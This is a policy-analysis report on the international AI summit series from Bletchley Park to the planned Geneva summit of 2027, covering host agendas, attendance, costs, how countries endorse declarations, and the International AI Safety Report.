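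The last limit on the host is domestic politics. The Swiss case is unusually open because members of parliament have tried to write part of the agenda. In autumn 2026 Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 other members of the lower house submitted a motion on severe AI risks. They wanted the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on the most powerful AI systems. The Federal Council opposed the motion but shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

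A broader effort has done better. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in early October that members from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, described motions from all the groups calling for more ambition and the money to match. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, is one of the people behind the motions, so he has reason to talk up their success. He wrote in late November that the Federal Council had hesitated at first but now recommended accepting them, and had begun to speak more ambitiously about the summit in public.

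If both chambers of the Swiss parliament pass a motion, the government must act on it. Members of parliament therefore have a formal way to put a subject on the Geneva agenda, which no foreign government has. Their results so far suggest that the Federal Council will accept pressure to be more ambitious about risk but does not want an instruction to launch treaty talks. This may be because it can raise its ambitions by itself but would need the major powers for treaty talks.

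### Do agendas simply follow the host's priorities?

Previous summits "reflected the character of their hosts", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*. It associates Bletchley Park with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and social impact, and New Delhi with development and inclusion. Velasco and colleagues also thought the focus of the first three had largely followed national priorities.

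Matches like these between a host's interests and its summit's theme are easy to find afterwards. If Paris had focused on innovation and Seoul on economic and social impact, those themes would have seemed just as natural, because France and South Korea both have AI companies to promote and workers to reassure. Better evidence would be a host stating its interest in advance and then building the summit around it.

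Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told the digitalswitzerland forum in September 2026 that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) also reports that he wanted Swiss business and research to supply most of the "innovation" half of the theme. Although his business audience may have affected his emphasis, he was describing an international summit as a way to promote his own country.

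At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Rösti said that Switzerland would use the 2027 summit to press for everyone to take part in AI, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is closer to India's agenda than to the case he made to Swiss investors. Inclusion has been on the summits' programme in some form since Seoul, under hosts as different as South Korea and India.

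Safety has stayed on the agenda even longer. It was the whole agenda at Bletchley Park, one of three themes at Seoul, part of a workstream in Paris and the subject of a working group in New Delhi. The second Swiss priority includes "safe use". If each host had followed only its own interests, at least one of them would probably have dropped safety. Companies have also taken part throughout, whatever the host thought of them.

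The Seoul summit is a rough test of how much the host matters. Britain, which had run the previous summit, helped organise this one too, and the guest list and two-part format stayed the same while the themes widened only a little. More changed in Paris, where Britain was no longer an organiser. That fits the idea that hosts shape agendas, but the comparison covers only two summits, and South Korea had less than seven months to prepare, which would have discouraged big changes anyway.

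The most likely explanation is that hosts find it easier to add topics than to remove them. Adding a topic pleases someone and causes the host little trouble, whereas removing one offends every government and company that has invested in it. Each host therefore shows its priorities through the topics it adds and puts first, while older topics stay on the agenda but get less space.

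## How have the size, format, timing and cost of the summits changed?

The first AI summit brought 29 delegations to a country house for two days. The fourth ran for six days at a convention centre in New Delhi and, by India's count, drew about 600,000 people. Each gap between summits has been longer than the last. Costs have not risen steadily, and the largest published figure is for the first summit.

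Figures in the table come from host governments, or from press reports if marked with an asterisk. A dash means the organisers do not appear to have published the information.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Geneva (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | The same | Nearly 100 countries* | More than 100 countries | – |
| Heads of state or government | A smaller group, on day two | The same group, online | – | More than 20 expected* | – |
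| Total participants | Hundreds* | Hundreds, some online* | About 1,500 at the main venue* | About 600,000, mostly visitors | – |
| Length | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days, in a 6-day programme | 6 days, with the exhibition | 2 days |
| Venue | Bletchley Park | Seoul and online | Grand Palais | Bharat Mandapam | Palexpo |
| Public access | By invitation | By invitation | Main venue by invitation | Open, with limits on the leaders' day | – |
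| Side events and exhibition | – | – | About 100 events | 500 sessions and a 70,000 m² exhibition | "Road to Geneva" events beforehand |
| Gap since the last summit | – | 6½ months | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Public cost | £27.7 million (one department) | – | – | 650 million rupees (to 9 March 2026) | 6 million francs (estimate) |

### Who do the attendance figures count?

The British figures count delegations. Britain had 28 guests, including the European Union. Adding Britain itself gives the "28 countries and the European Union" that a minister mentioned in the House of Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In a comparison that appeared in the Lokmat Times, the former Indian minister Chandrasekhar put attendance at the British summit in the hundreds, with about the same in Seoul and a few thousand in Paris. He was promoting India's summit at the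 time, so he had a reason to make the earlier ones look small, but the rough scale is plausible.

Pillaudin (2025) reported about 1,500 guests at the Grand Palais, the main venue of the Paris summit. Jackson (2025), in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, reported "leaders from nearly 100 countries", who probably included many ministers as well as presidents and prime ministers.

The New Delhi attendance figure mostly counts visitors. NeGD reported about 600,000 people in person and more than 900,000 views of the live stream. Another government source, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public*, presents the 600,000 as a measure of public interest, and The Tribune's *Vaishnaw* reported that over 500,000 visitors attended the exhibition. It is unclear whether someone who came on three days was counted once or three times. The number of countries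 that sent delegations, more than 100, is a better comparison with Bletchley Park's 29 delegations. By that measure, the summit has grown to about three and a half times its original size.

On the opening day, Lokmat Times (2026) reported that India expected more than 20 heads of state and government and 60 ministers and vice-ministers. Most delegations therefore came without their country's leader. Velasco and colleagues warn that mixing leaders and ministers can cause tension and make some governments look less committed than others. They point to the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, as groups with clear expectations about who attends.

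### From a ministers' meeting to a public exhibition

Like the Bletchley Park summit, the Seoul summit had a full meeting for ministers and a smaller one for leaders, but the leaders met first and did so online. With a video call, leaders don't have to travel and the host needs much less security, but the leaders have little chance to talk privately between sessions.

In Paris the leaders' meeting became one part of a much larger programme. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives the summit's dates as 10 and 11 February 2025, while the French government's *France 2030* (2025) gives them as 6 to 11 February. The longer period includes scientific days at Saclay (south of Paris), a weekend of art and culture announced by the French Ministry of Culture, and a business day at Station F, a start-up campus.

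Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, told members of parliament beforehand that the week would include about 100 events, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). So many people wanted to come that the Grand Palais could not hold them all. She also named an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. That required bringing companies, researchers and investors to the same city, which a meeting of 29 ministers could not have done.

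India went further with its public exhibition, which covered more than 70,000 square metres, about ten football pitches, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). The exhibition had thirteen country pavilions, including one that African countries shared. Russia, which Britain had not invited to Bletchley Park, had its own pavilion.

Counts of exhibitors range from more than 300, in NeGD's *AI Moves from Labs to Life*, to more than 850, in a later CIOL report. The Northeast Herald reported that organisers had run more than 500 preparatory events in India and abroad before the summit. An event this big also carries more risk of embarrassment for the host government, and India's opposition parties called the handling of the summit "inept and inefficient".

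The Geneva summit looks like a return to a shorter meeting. BAKOM has announced two days at Palexpo, an exhibition and conference centre. Its outline does not mention a public exhibition, though other organisations may provide one. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* promises a "major side event" to connect Swiss firms with international ones.

An event listing that names BAKOM's parent ministry as an organiser places the summit alongside the AI for Good conference. The 2026 conference had more than 100 demonstrations of AI and robotics, national pavilions and several tiers of sponsors, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). Switzerland could therefore have an expo alongside its summit without running it.

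### The gaps between summits

The gaps between the summits' opening days are 202, 265, 371 and 490 days, each 30 to 40 per cent longer than the one before. Nobody seems to have planned this. The series looks annual because there has been one summit in every calendar year since 2023, but the date has moved from November to May, then February, then June. The average gap is just under 11 months. If the next summit after Geneva is in 2028, the gap could be anything from six to 18 months.

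The British government considered the pace of AI development when it chose the date of its summit. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes AI as developing "at an unprecedented speed". One of the organisers told a UK Parliament committee that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and that OpenAI and others would release new models in 2024. GPT-4 was then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. At that pace, summits six months apart could keep up with each generation of models. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so several will appear between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

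A long gap between summits matters most when something unexpected happens. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match American ones at a much lower cost. The Paris summit was only weeks away, so it was too late to rebuild the programme, but leaders could soon discuss the news in person. If the release had come just after the summit, they would have waited a year for the next one. A host could organise a video meeting like Seoul's faster, because it needs no hall or motorcades, but no host has called one since.

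Velasco and colleagues say that regular meetings can strengthen commitment, but that a summit every six months strains its organisers and may leave too little time to carry out old promises or prepare new ones. The meetings could then become repetitive. Poorer countries would also struggle to send well-prepared delegations so often. Velasco and colleagues prefer a yearly summit with a smaller meeting in between.

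The sixteen months before the Geneva summit are long enough for consultations, preparatory events and serious bargaining, if governments use them well. A gap this long probably does little harm to a broad statement of principles. It would be a bigger problem for an agreement on how to test particular models, which might be obsolete before ministers met again.

### What size does to negotiation

If every delegation speaks for three minutes, one round of the table takes about an hour and a half with 29 delegations and five hours with 100. The number of possible two-way conversations rises from 406 to 4,950, though not all of them are needed. A large meeting can't work through a disputed paragraph the way a small one can, so delegations have to bargain beforehand or in a side room, and speeches fill the main session.

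The main advantages of small meetings are that people may speak more candidly and can reach a decision faster. The best example from the series is the safety-testing statement from the second day at Bletchley Park, though it is hard to say how much the group's size helped, because China was also absent. A larger group of close allies might have agreed just as easily, and China's presence might have prevented agreement even in a smaller group.

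One argument for large summits is legitimacy, since governments left out of the discussion have less reason to accept the result. Velasco and colleagues note the criticism that exclusive groups amount to "a small club of rich countries". A large summit also reaches countries that use AI without building the most advanced systems. But Velasco and colleagues warn that opening a summit to every country risks a vague agenda and watered-down results.

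Larger summits also give leaders more reasons to come. In New Delhi, Macron and Modi visited a French pavilion of 29 companies at the start of a joint year of innovation between the two countries. A minister told India's parliament that companies and others announced more than $250 billion of investment commitments during the event (The Tribune, *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*). Many of those companies would presumably have invested anyway, but a leader can still go home with an investment announcement even if the declaration is bland. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of how much governments care about agreeing on rules for AI.

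The Paris and New Delhi summits attracted similar numbers of countries, so size alone can't explain why the United States rejected the Paris declaration but endorsed New Delhi's. Upadhyay (2026), in *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026*, credits India's decision to talk about AI's benefits more than its risks. If he is right, a large summit can still reach agreement by choosing subjects that few governments object to. Subjects that more governments object to would then need another meeting, or a smaller one at the same summit.

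### Can a closed core survive inside an expo?

France and India both held closed meetings while the public attended other parts of the summit. Hickok and colleagues complain that the summits often resemble trade shows, but by their account the crowds did little to make the diplomacy more open.

The leaders' group at Bletchley Park was small as well as closed, and neither France nor India appears to have kept an equivalent. A closed session with dozens of delegations loses much of the candour and speed that would justify excluding the public, and it also lacks the legitimacy of an open meeting.

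A head of government who spends two days in New Delhi also has to fit a private discussion of AI risks around a speech, a pavilion visit and trade meetings. The host's officials are short of time too, because they have to manage hundreds of thousands of visitors.

A host could still hold a small core meeting by inviting 20 governments to a half-day session with a narrow agenda and running the exhibition on another day. But it would then have to publicly exclude 80 other governments. Britain did not face this problem on the same scale because only 29 delegations attended its summit.

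### Who pays?

The series has no common budget, so each host has to fund its own summit. The Bletchley Park summit cost Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is nearly £1 million for each delegation.

India had spent 65 crore rupees (650 million rupees, or about $7 million) on its summit by 9 March 2026. Exhibitors at the summit's expo paid 69 crore for space and related services, according to Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit generated Rs 69 cr in revenue* (2026), so on these figures the expo's revenue more than covered the spending. Through an information request, Upadhyay obtained a figure of about 67 crore for the sale of space alone.

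ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the federal government planned to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit. In August, however, the Swiss Federal Council estimated that "the main event" would cost around 6 million francs ($7 million to $8 million) and did not say that the government would pay all of it. In January it had said that the existing budget covered the costs, with additional contributions from third parties, but it has not published their share. Taxpayers might therefore pay less than 6 million francs for the main event, while the total with side events could be higher.

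At rough exchange rates, the British figure for Bletchley Park is about five times either of the other two. The comparison is shaky because the British figure covers one ministry for one year, the Indian figure may leave out late bills and other agencies' spending, and the Swiss figure is a forecast. Britain also had only five months to prepare and used a historic site, whereas India and Switzerland chose exhibition centres. Either factor could have raised the cost, but the British government's answer gives no breakdown.

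Most governments could afford a bill of $7 million, but would find it harder to provide a suitable venue, enough hotels, security for 20 or more leaders, and officials who can spend a year on the preparations. Switzerland can manage on what Netzwoche called a rather small budget partly because Geneva often hosts international meetings. India could sell exhibition space because companies want Indian customers. A small, poor country would find it much harder to raise money that way, and would have to pay its bills before it knew whether the presidents and chief executives were coming.

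The hosts so far fit this explanation. Four of the five are rich countries, and India has one of the world's largest economies. The United Arab Emirates, expected to host in 2028, is also rich. No African or Latin American country has hosted, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile were all on the guest list for the first summit. Money may not be the only reason, since none of them is known to have volunteered. Velasco and colleagues suggest that two countries with different resources could host together, which would spread the cost but could lead to a stalemate if they disagreed.

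## How do countries sign up to what a summit produces, and what does signing commit them to?

A government joins an AI summit's declaration by letting the host list it as an endorser. Joining creates no legal duty and doesn't require other governments' permission. These opt-in declarations take effect with whichever countries endorse them. People usually say that countries "sign" them, though there may not be a physical signature.

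### How a host makes an opt-in declaration

The process is clearest in the European Union's documents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs approval from the member governments before it can endorse a summit text on the EU's behalf, so each stage leaves a dated record.

The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out how the EU handled the Paris statement. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told member governments that it intended to endorse whatever statements came out of the summit, and two weeks later they authorised it to negotiate. The Commission showed national officials drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. The final version was ready on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. Member governments then had two days to approve it, and all of them did,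 according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The draft statement changed little between 30 January and 7 February 2025. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, printed the 30 January draft in *Leaked*. The 7 February version, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), changes one sentence about governance and adds a footnote. Both versions have "XX" where the number of countries would go.

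India's declaration followed a similar path in less time. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates from 15 January, a month before the New Delhi summit. By 10 February Indian officials had sent round a revised draft, now available as the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The published declaration has the same wording apart from small corrections. The draft lists the placeholders A, B and C under "Endorsing countries" at the bottom.

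By the time delegations reached New Delhi, almost the only thing left to settle was who would sign. India delayed publishing the statement by a day to collect more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). More than 70 had signed by then, although TIME noted that few details of the text were public.

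Countries can join a declaration after it is published. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the British government simply added a line to its web page.

Every participant has to accept a consensus text, or at least not object to it. If one government refuses a sentence, the others can delete it, make it vague enough for the objector to accept, or publish nothing. The host of an AI summit can also keep the sentence and publish the text without the objector's signature, as France did in Paris.

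### Who endorsed which text?

| Text | Date | Endorsers | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 company names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration, with its annex on safety science | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
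| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at first; later counts reach 64 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 international organisations at first; 91 in all within days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi's voluntary side texts | February 2026 | No separate list in the declaration | – | – | – |

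News reports give conflicting totals for nearly all of these texts, mostly because people count different things on different days.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including Britain, and the EU, for a total of 29. Counts of 28 leave out either the EU or Britain. *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives 29 signatories, which was correct at the time. New Zealand has since joined, bringing the total to 30.

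The Bletchley statement on safety testing has no list of endorsers. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Britain, as chair, recorded what the leaders and companies present had "recognised". The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), also a chair's statement, reports that the countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to support an international scientific report. A chair's statement is quicker to produce than a declaration, but it relies on the host's account of what the others agreed to.

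China endorsed none of the Seoul texts, although some accounts treat Seoul as a continuation of Bletchley Park with the same participants. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the full lists of endorsers in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration has the same eleven names as the Bletchley statement on testing, so China's absence from it is unsurprising. Its absence from the ministers' text is more notable, because it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

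Brazil and Ireland, like China, are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley Park, are on it. The UK government (2024) said in its programme that representatives of 30 countries would attend the ministers' session, which matches the 28 from Bletchley Park plus the two newcomers. If all 30 came, China, Brazil and Ireland attended the session but did not endorse its text. But a country missing from the list isn't always protesting. Ireland belongs to the EU, which did endorse the text, and it is hard to imagine what Ireland would have objected to that the EU did not.

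The Paris statement had 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union as signatories at publication, according to Business Standard's *AI Action Summit in Paris calls for human-centric approach towards AI use* (2025). CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists 64, including the Vatican. Late additions would explain the rise. The copy of the statement attributed to the French Foreign Ministry opens with "participants from over 100 countries", but that figure refers to attendance, and roughly 40 of those countries did not endorse the statement.

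The New Delhi totals seem more inconsistent but can be reconciled. India announced 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to the IT ministry in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so the embassy probably copied it between updates. Without the two organisations, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for farming in poor countries), the final total is 89 countries, slightly below the "more than 90" that Hickok and colleagues give.

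The EU and its 27 members all endorsed separately, and together they make up nearly a third of the names on the embassy's list. Only six EU members were at Bletchley Park in 2023, so some of the growth since then comes from listing governments that the EU had already represented.

### Why did the United States refuse in Paris and agree in New Delhi?

The hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits both invited around 100 countries and wrote a broad, non-binding declaration, and the Trump administration was in office both times. China endorsed both declarations. The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris declaration but accepted the New Delhi one.

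The American conditions for the Paris statement are known only through press reports. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the US government wanted the statement to make no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. French officials left out existential risk, but the statement lists "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities. Its endorsers also welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use and backed two planned UN bodies on AI.

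| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Several resolutions and bodies, by name | No mention in the text |
| Environment | Sustainability as a priority; an energy observatory | The value of energy-efficient systems |
| Safety and risk | A paragraph on trust and safety; risks to information integrity | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; neither "safety" nor "risk" appears |
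| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| National control | Countries' "ownership" of their own strategies | Respect for national sovereignty and national laws |
| The word "voluntary" | Once, about earlier pledges | Ten times |

India's declaration would meet all three reported conditions, unless its passage on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources counts against it. Even that passage offers efficient technology as the remedy. Before the Paris summit, Transformer suggested that the draft's focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the Americans from signing. None of these words appears in India's declaration.

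India probably got the American signature largely by leaving out what the Americans disliked. But there is no record of who asked for which change, and Indian officials may have preferred this wording anyway. Brookings describes the New Delhi summit as the end of a gradual shift from safety towards spreading AI's benefits, which suited India, as a developing country, as well as the United States.

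Britain's behaviour is harder to explain by the wording. A government spokesperson said that Britain had refused the Paris statement partly because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance", yet Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less about global governance. Britain may not have wanted to be on a different side from the United States. Before the Paris summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the United States did. If that was the motive, India gained Britain's endorsement by persuading the United States to endorse the declaration.

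The New Delhi statement has more signatories than the Paris one and covers fewer subjects, but its commitments are only slightly weaker, because the Paris statement had few to weaken. Bradley thought the leaked draft of the Paris statement contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". The firmest promises in the final version were to keep addressing AI's risks to information and to continue work on transparency. The New Delhi equivalent, a promise to "work to foster shared understanding", is slightly vaguer. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public, and critics had said much the same about the Paris statement.

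The declarations had already weakened more between Seoul and Paris. Ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from an advanced AI system would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the most specific plan in any of the governments' declarations, but the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. The declarations therefore lost their most demanding content and the support of the United States at the same time, which is the opposite of weakening commitments to gain wider support.

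At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which further suggests that a text can mention risk and still win wide support. But President Biden was in office then, and the declaration had 29 names rather than 91. What a government will endorse seems to depend at least as much on who is in power as on how many others are signing.

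### What does a signature mean in law?

Signing one of these declarations does not legally commit a government to anything. The EU handles them under its procedure for "non-binding instruments", and India's text describes the summit's guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". None of the declarations includes a penalty or a procedure for leaving. A government can stop following one immediately, whereas the United States has to wait a year to leave the climate convention.

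What signing commits a country to also depends on the verbs in the declaration. At Bletchley Park, governments "resolved" to do several things, including supporting a network of research on the safety of advanced AI. In New Delhi, they mostly "took note", which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that a document exists without approving or disapproving of it.

The declaration treats most of India's side texts this way, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. For two others, a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI and a set of principles on efficient systems, it uses the verb "recognize". A country did not join any of these schemes or promise to follow them by endorsing the declaration.

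Governments can also endorse a text while reserving their position on part of it. Italy approved the EU's endorsement of the Paris statement but put on record that it would decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" announced there, because too few details were available. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, so its endorsers took no position on military uses.

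### What does it mean in politics?

A non-binding promise can still lead to action if somebody takes charge of it. Governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Britain had no legal obligation to act, but the report went ahead because it had the staff and the will to start the work. Governments also shared a plan for the Seoul thresholds, but no single government was responsible for carrying it out.

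Declarations can also provide material for binding rules. Velasco and colleagues say the EU built on commitments from the early summits, including some by companies, when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. But they advocate for the summit series, and the EU might have reached similar rules without it.

Hosts treat the number of signatures as a measure of a summit's success. Rediff's *India AI Impact Summit Declaration Signed* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw compared India's total with the "about 60" for Paris and predicted that it would pass 80. Some 60 governments and regional bodies endorsed the Paris statement, but CSIS observed that the news focused mainly on the two that did not. A host who expects to be judged on signatures and refusals has a strong reason to write a statement that every country will accept.

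A government's signature on a summit declaration does not reliably predict what it will do afterwards. In June 2026, four months after the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, unveiled a separate American "Declaration on AI Opportunity" in Washington. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration used the occasion to reject efforts to create a global framework for governing AI. This did not contradict the New Delhi Declaration, which proposes no such framework, but it showed that the American signature did not mark a return to international rule-making.

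### Is it better for different groups to sign different texts?

Diplomats call this arrangement variable geometry. It arises because each host writes its own text and each government decides for itself whether to sign, though nobody seems to have chosen it for the series as a whole.

Each country decides for itself whether to sign, so willing governments can go ahead without the others. The ten countries and the EU that discussed safety testing at Bletchley Park met again at leaders' level in Seoul, where they endorsed an annex on linking their work on the science of AI safety. If all 29 Bletchley participants had needed to agree, China could have blocked the annex. Smaller states also benefit, as when Costa Rica and Guatemala were able to join the New Delhi Declaration days after the summit without reopening the text.

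The drawback is that the texts accumulate without replacing one another. Four summits have produced at least eight intergovernmental declarations and statements, not counting India's side texts. The Paris endorsers commended the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but the New Delhi Declaration mentions no earlier summit. It is therefore unclear whether it leaves out catastrophic harm because governments have changed their minds or only because they were discussing something else.

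There is also no common baseline. Of all these texts, the United States, Britain and China have jointly endorsed only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Their most recent joint position on the dangers of advanced AI is still the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States endorsed under an administration that has since left office. Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are absent from India's list. They may have objected to something, or they may simply not have got round to endorsing the later text.

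Letting countries choose which commitments to join also makes promises harder to track, because a monitor would first have to work out which governments had promised what. A consensus text would give every government the same list of promises, though that alone would not solve the tracking problem.

Under a consensus rule, there would probably have been no Paris statement, or one much more like New Delhi's. The value of being able to publish over a country's objection therefore depends on the host. France did so, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not sign. India wanted every major power to sign, and its text was about as cautious as if unanimous consent had been required. A host that wants both breadth and substance could publish a general declaration for everyone and a more demanding one for willing governments, as Britain did on successive days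 at Bletchley Park.

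## What carries over from one summit to the next?

A 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues lists work that a secretariat could do for the AI summits, such as handling logistics, managing communications and tracking commitments. Nobody has that job, but parts of it still get done because people continue working on some deliverables, and others fall due, after the host that arranged them has finished.

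| What a secretariat would do | What the summits have instead | Who keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare shared evidence | The International AI Safety Report | Britain, with help from a Canadian institute |
| Remind participants of deadlines | Company pledges that fall due at the next summit | The companies and the next host |
| Run technical work between meetings | A network of AI safety institutes | Each member's own government |
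| Manage joint projects | Foundations and online platforms | Their funders, or the government that set them up |
| Brief the next host | Informal contact between officials | The outgoing and incoming hosts |

### Shared evidence: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. Its nearest model is the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The UK government said the practice of the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the report's guiding principles.

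Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley Park summit and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In February 2024 the UK government published the rules for the report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules scheduled a first version for the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one for the fourth.

Those dates suited the summit calendar of the time, with a meeting in South Korea in the spring and one in France towards the end of the year. The interim version came out in May 2024, in time for Seoul. France then held its summit in February 2025 instead, and the full report appeared on 29 January, twelve days before the opening. Bengio's team published two shorter "Key Updates" in autumn 2025 and a second edition in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. No summit declaration requires the team to time its reports this way. It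 presumably does so because ministers are most likely to read a report about AI just before attending a summit on it.

Countries take part by nominating an expert to an advisory panel, which must meet at least twice while the writers work on a report. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio chooses the writers and decides the scope and final wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

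Governments have much less control over the International AI Safety Report than over IPCC reports, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. No government can hold up the AI report by objecting to a sentence, which helps it come out before a summit. But a government can nominate an expert and later ignore the findings, since it never agreed to them.

Governments have chosen different kinds of people for the panel. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil a professor of computer science, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names Bronwyn Fox as the country's representative for the first edition, and its *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, for the second. Australia's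 seat was empty in July 2025, between the two editions.

The panel is the closest thing the summit series has to a membership list. Its seats were originally based on the Bletchley Park guest list, and by mid-2025 they covered 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The rules call for a review of the membership after each summit, but the panel for the second edition was about the same size, while the summits had grown to about 100 countries. Most of the governments that have joined since 2023 therefore have no nominee. Some of them may feel better represented by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has published a *Preliminary Report*.

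### Who runs the report, and will there be another?

The report has a secretariat, which recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the edits. But this secretariat has no role in running the summits.

The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names eight secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Britain presumably pays for the eight, since they work for a government body. Who pays for the five at Mila is less clear, and the report as a whole does not seem to have a public budget.

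In January 2025 Britain promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain also confirmed Bengio as chair for that year. It expected discussions at the UN, among the safety institutes and in other forums to inform the choice of a home.

A year later, Bengio chaired the second edition as well, and the secretariat was still at the British institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Britain has apparently not announced a permanent home or a third edition since then. If the writers kept to their usual timing, the next edition would come out in May or June 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit.

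The temporary arrangement has lasted through two editions. It depends on British ministers thinking the report is worth the money, and they could stop paying without asking any of the countries on the panel. Mila's staff might be able to carry on, and the report already has its own website, so a change of host would be less disruptive. But another government or organisation would have to offer to host it, and none is known to have done so.

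### Deadlines: how a promise binds the next host

At Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A framework sets out which risks from the company's most advanced models it would consider intolerable, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model comes close to posing one. In the extreme case, the company is supposed not to develop or release the model.

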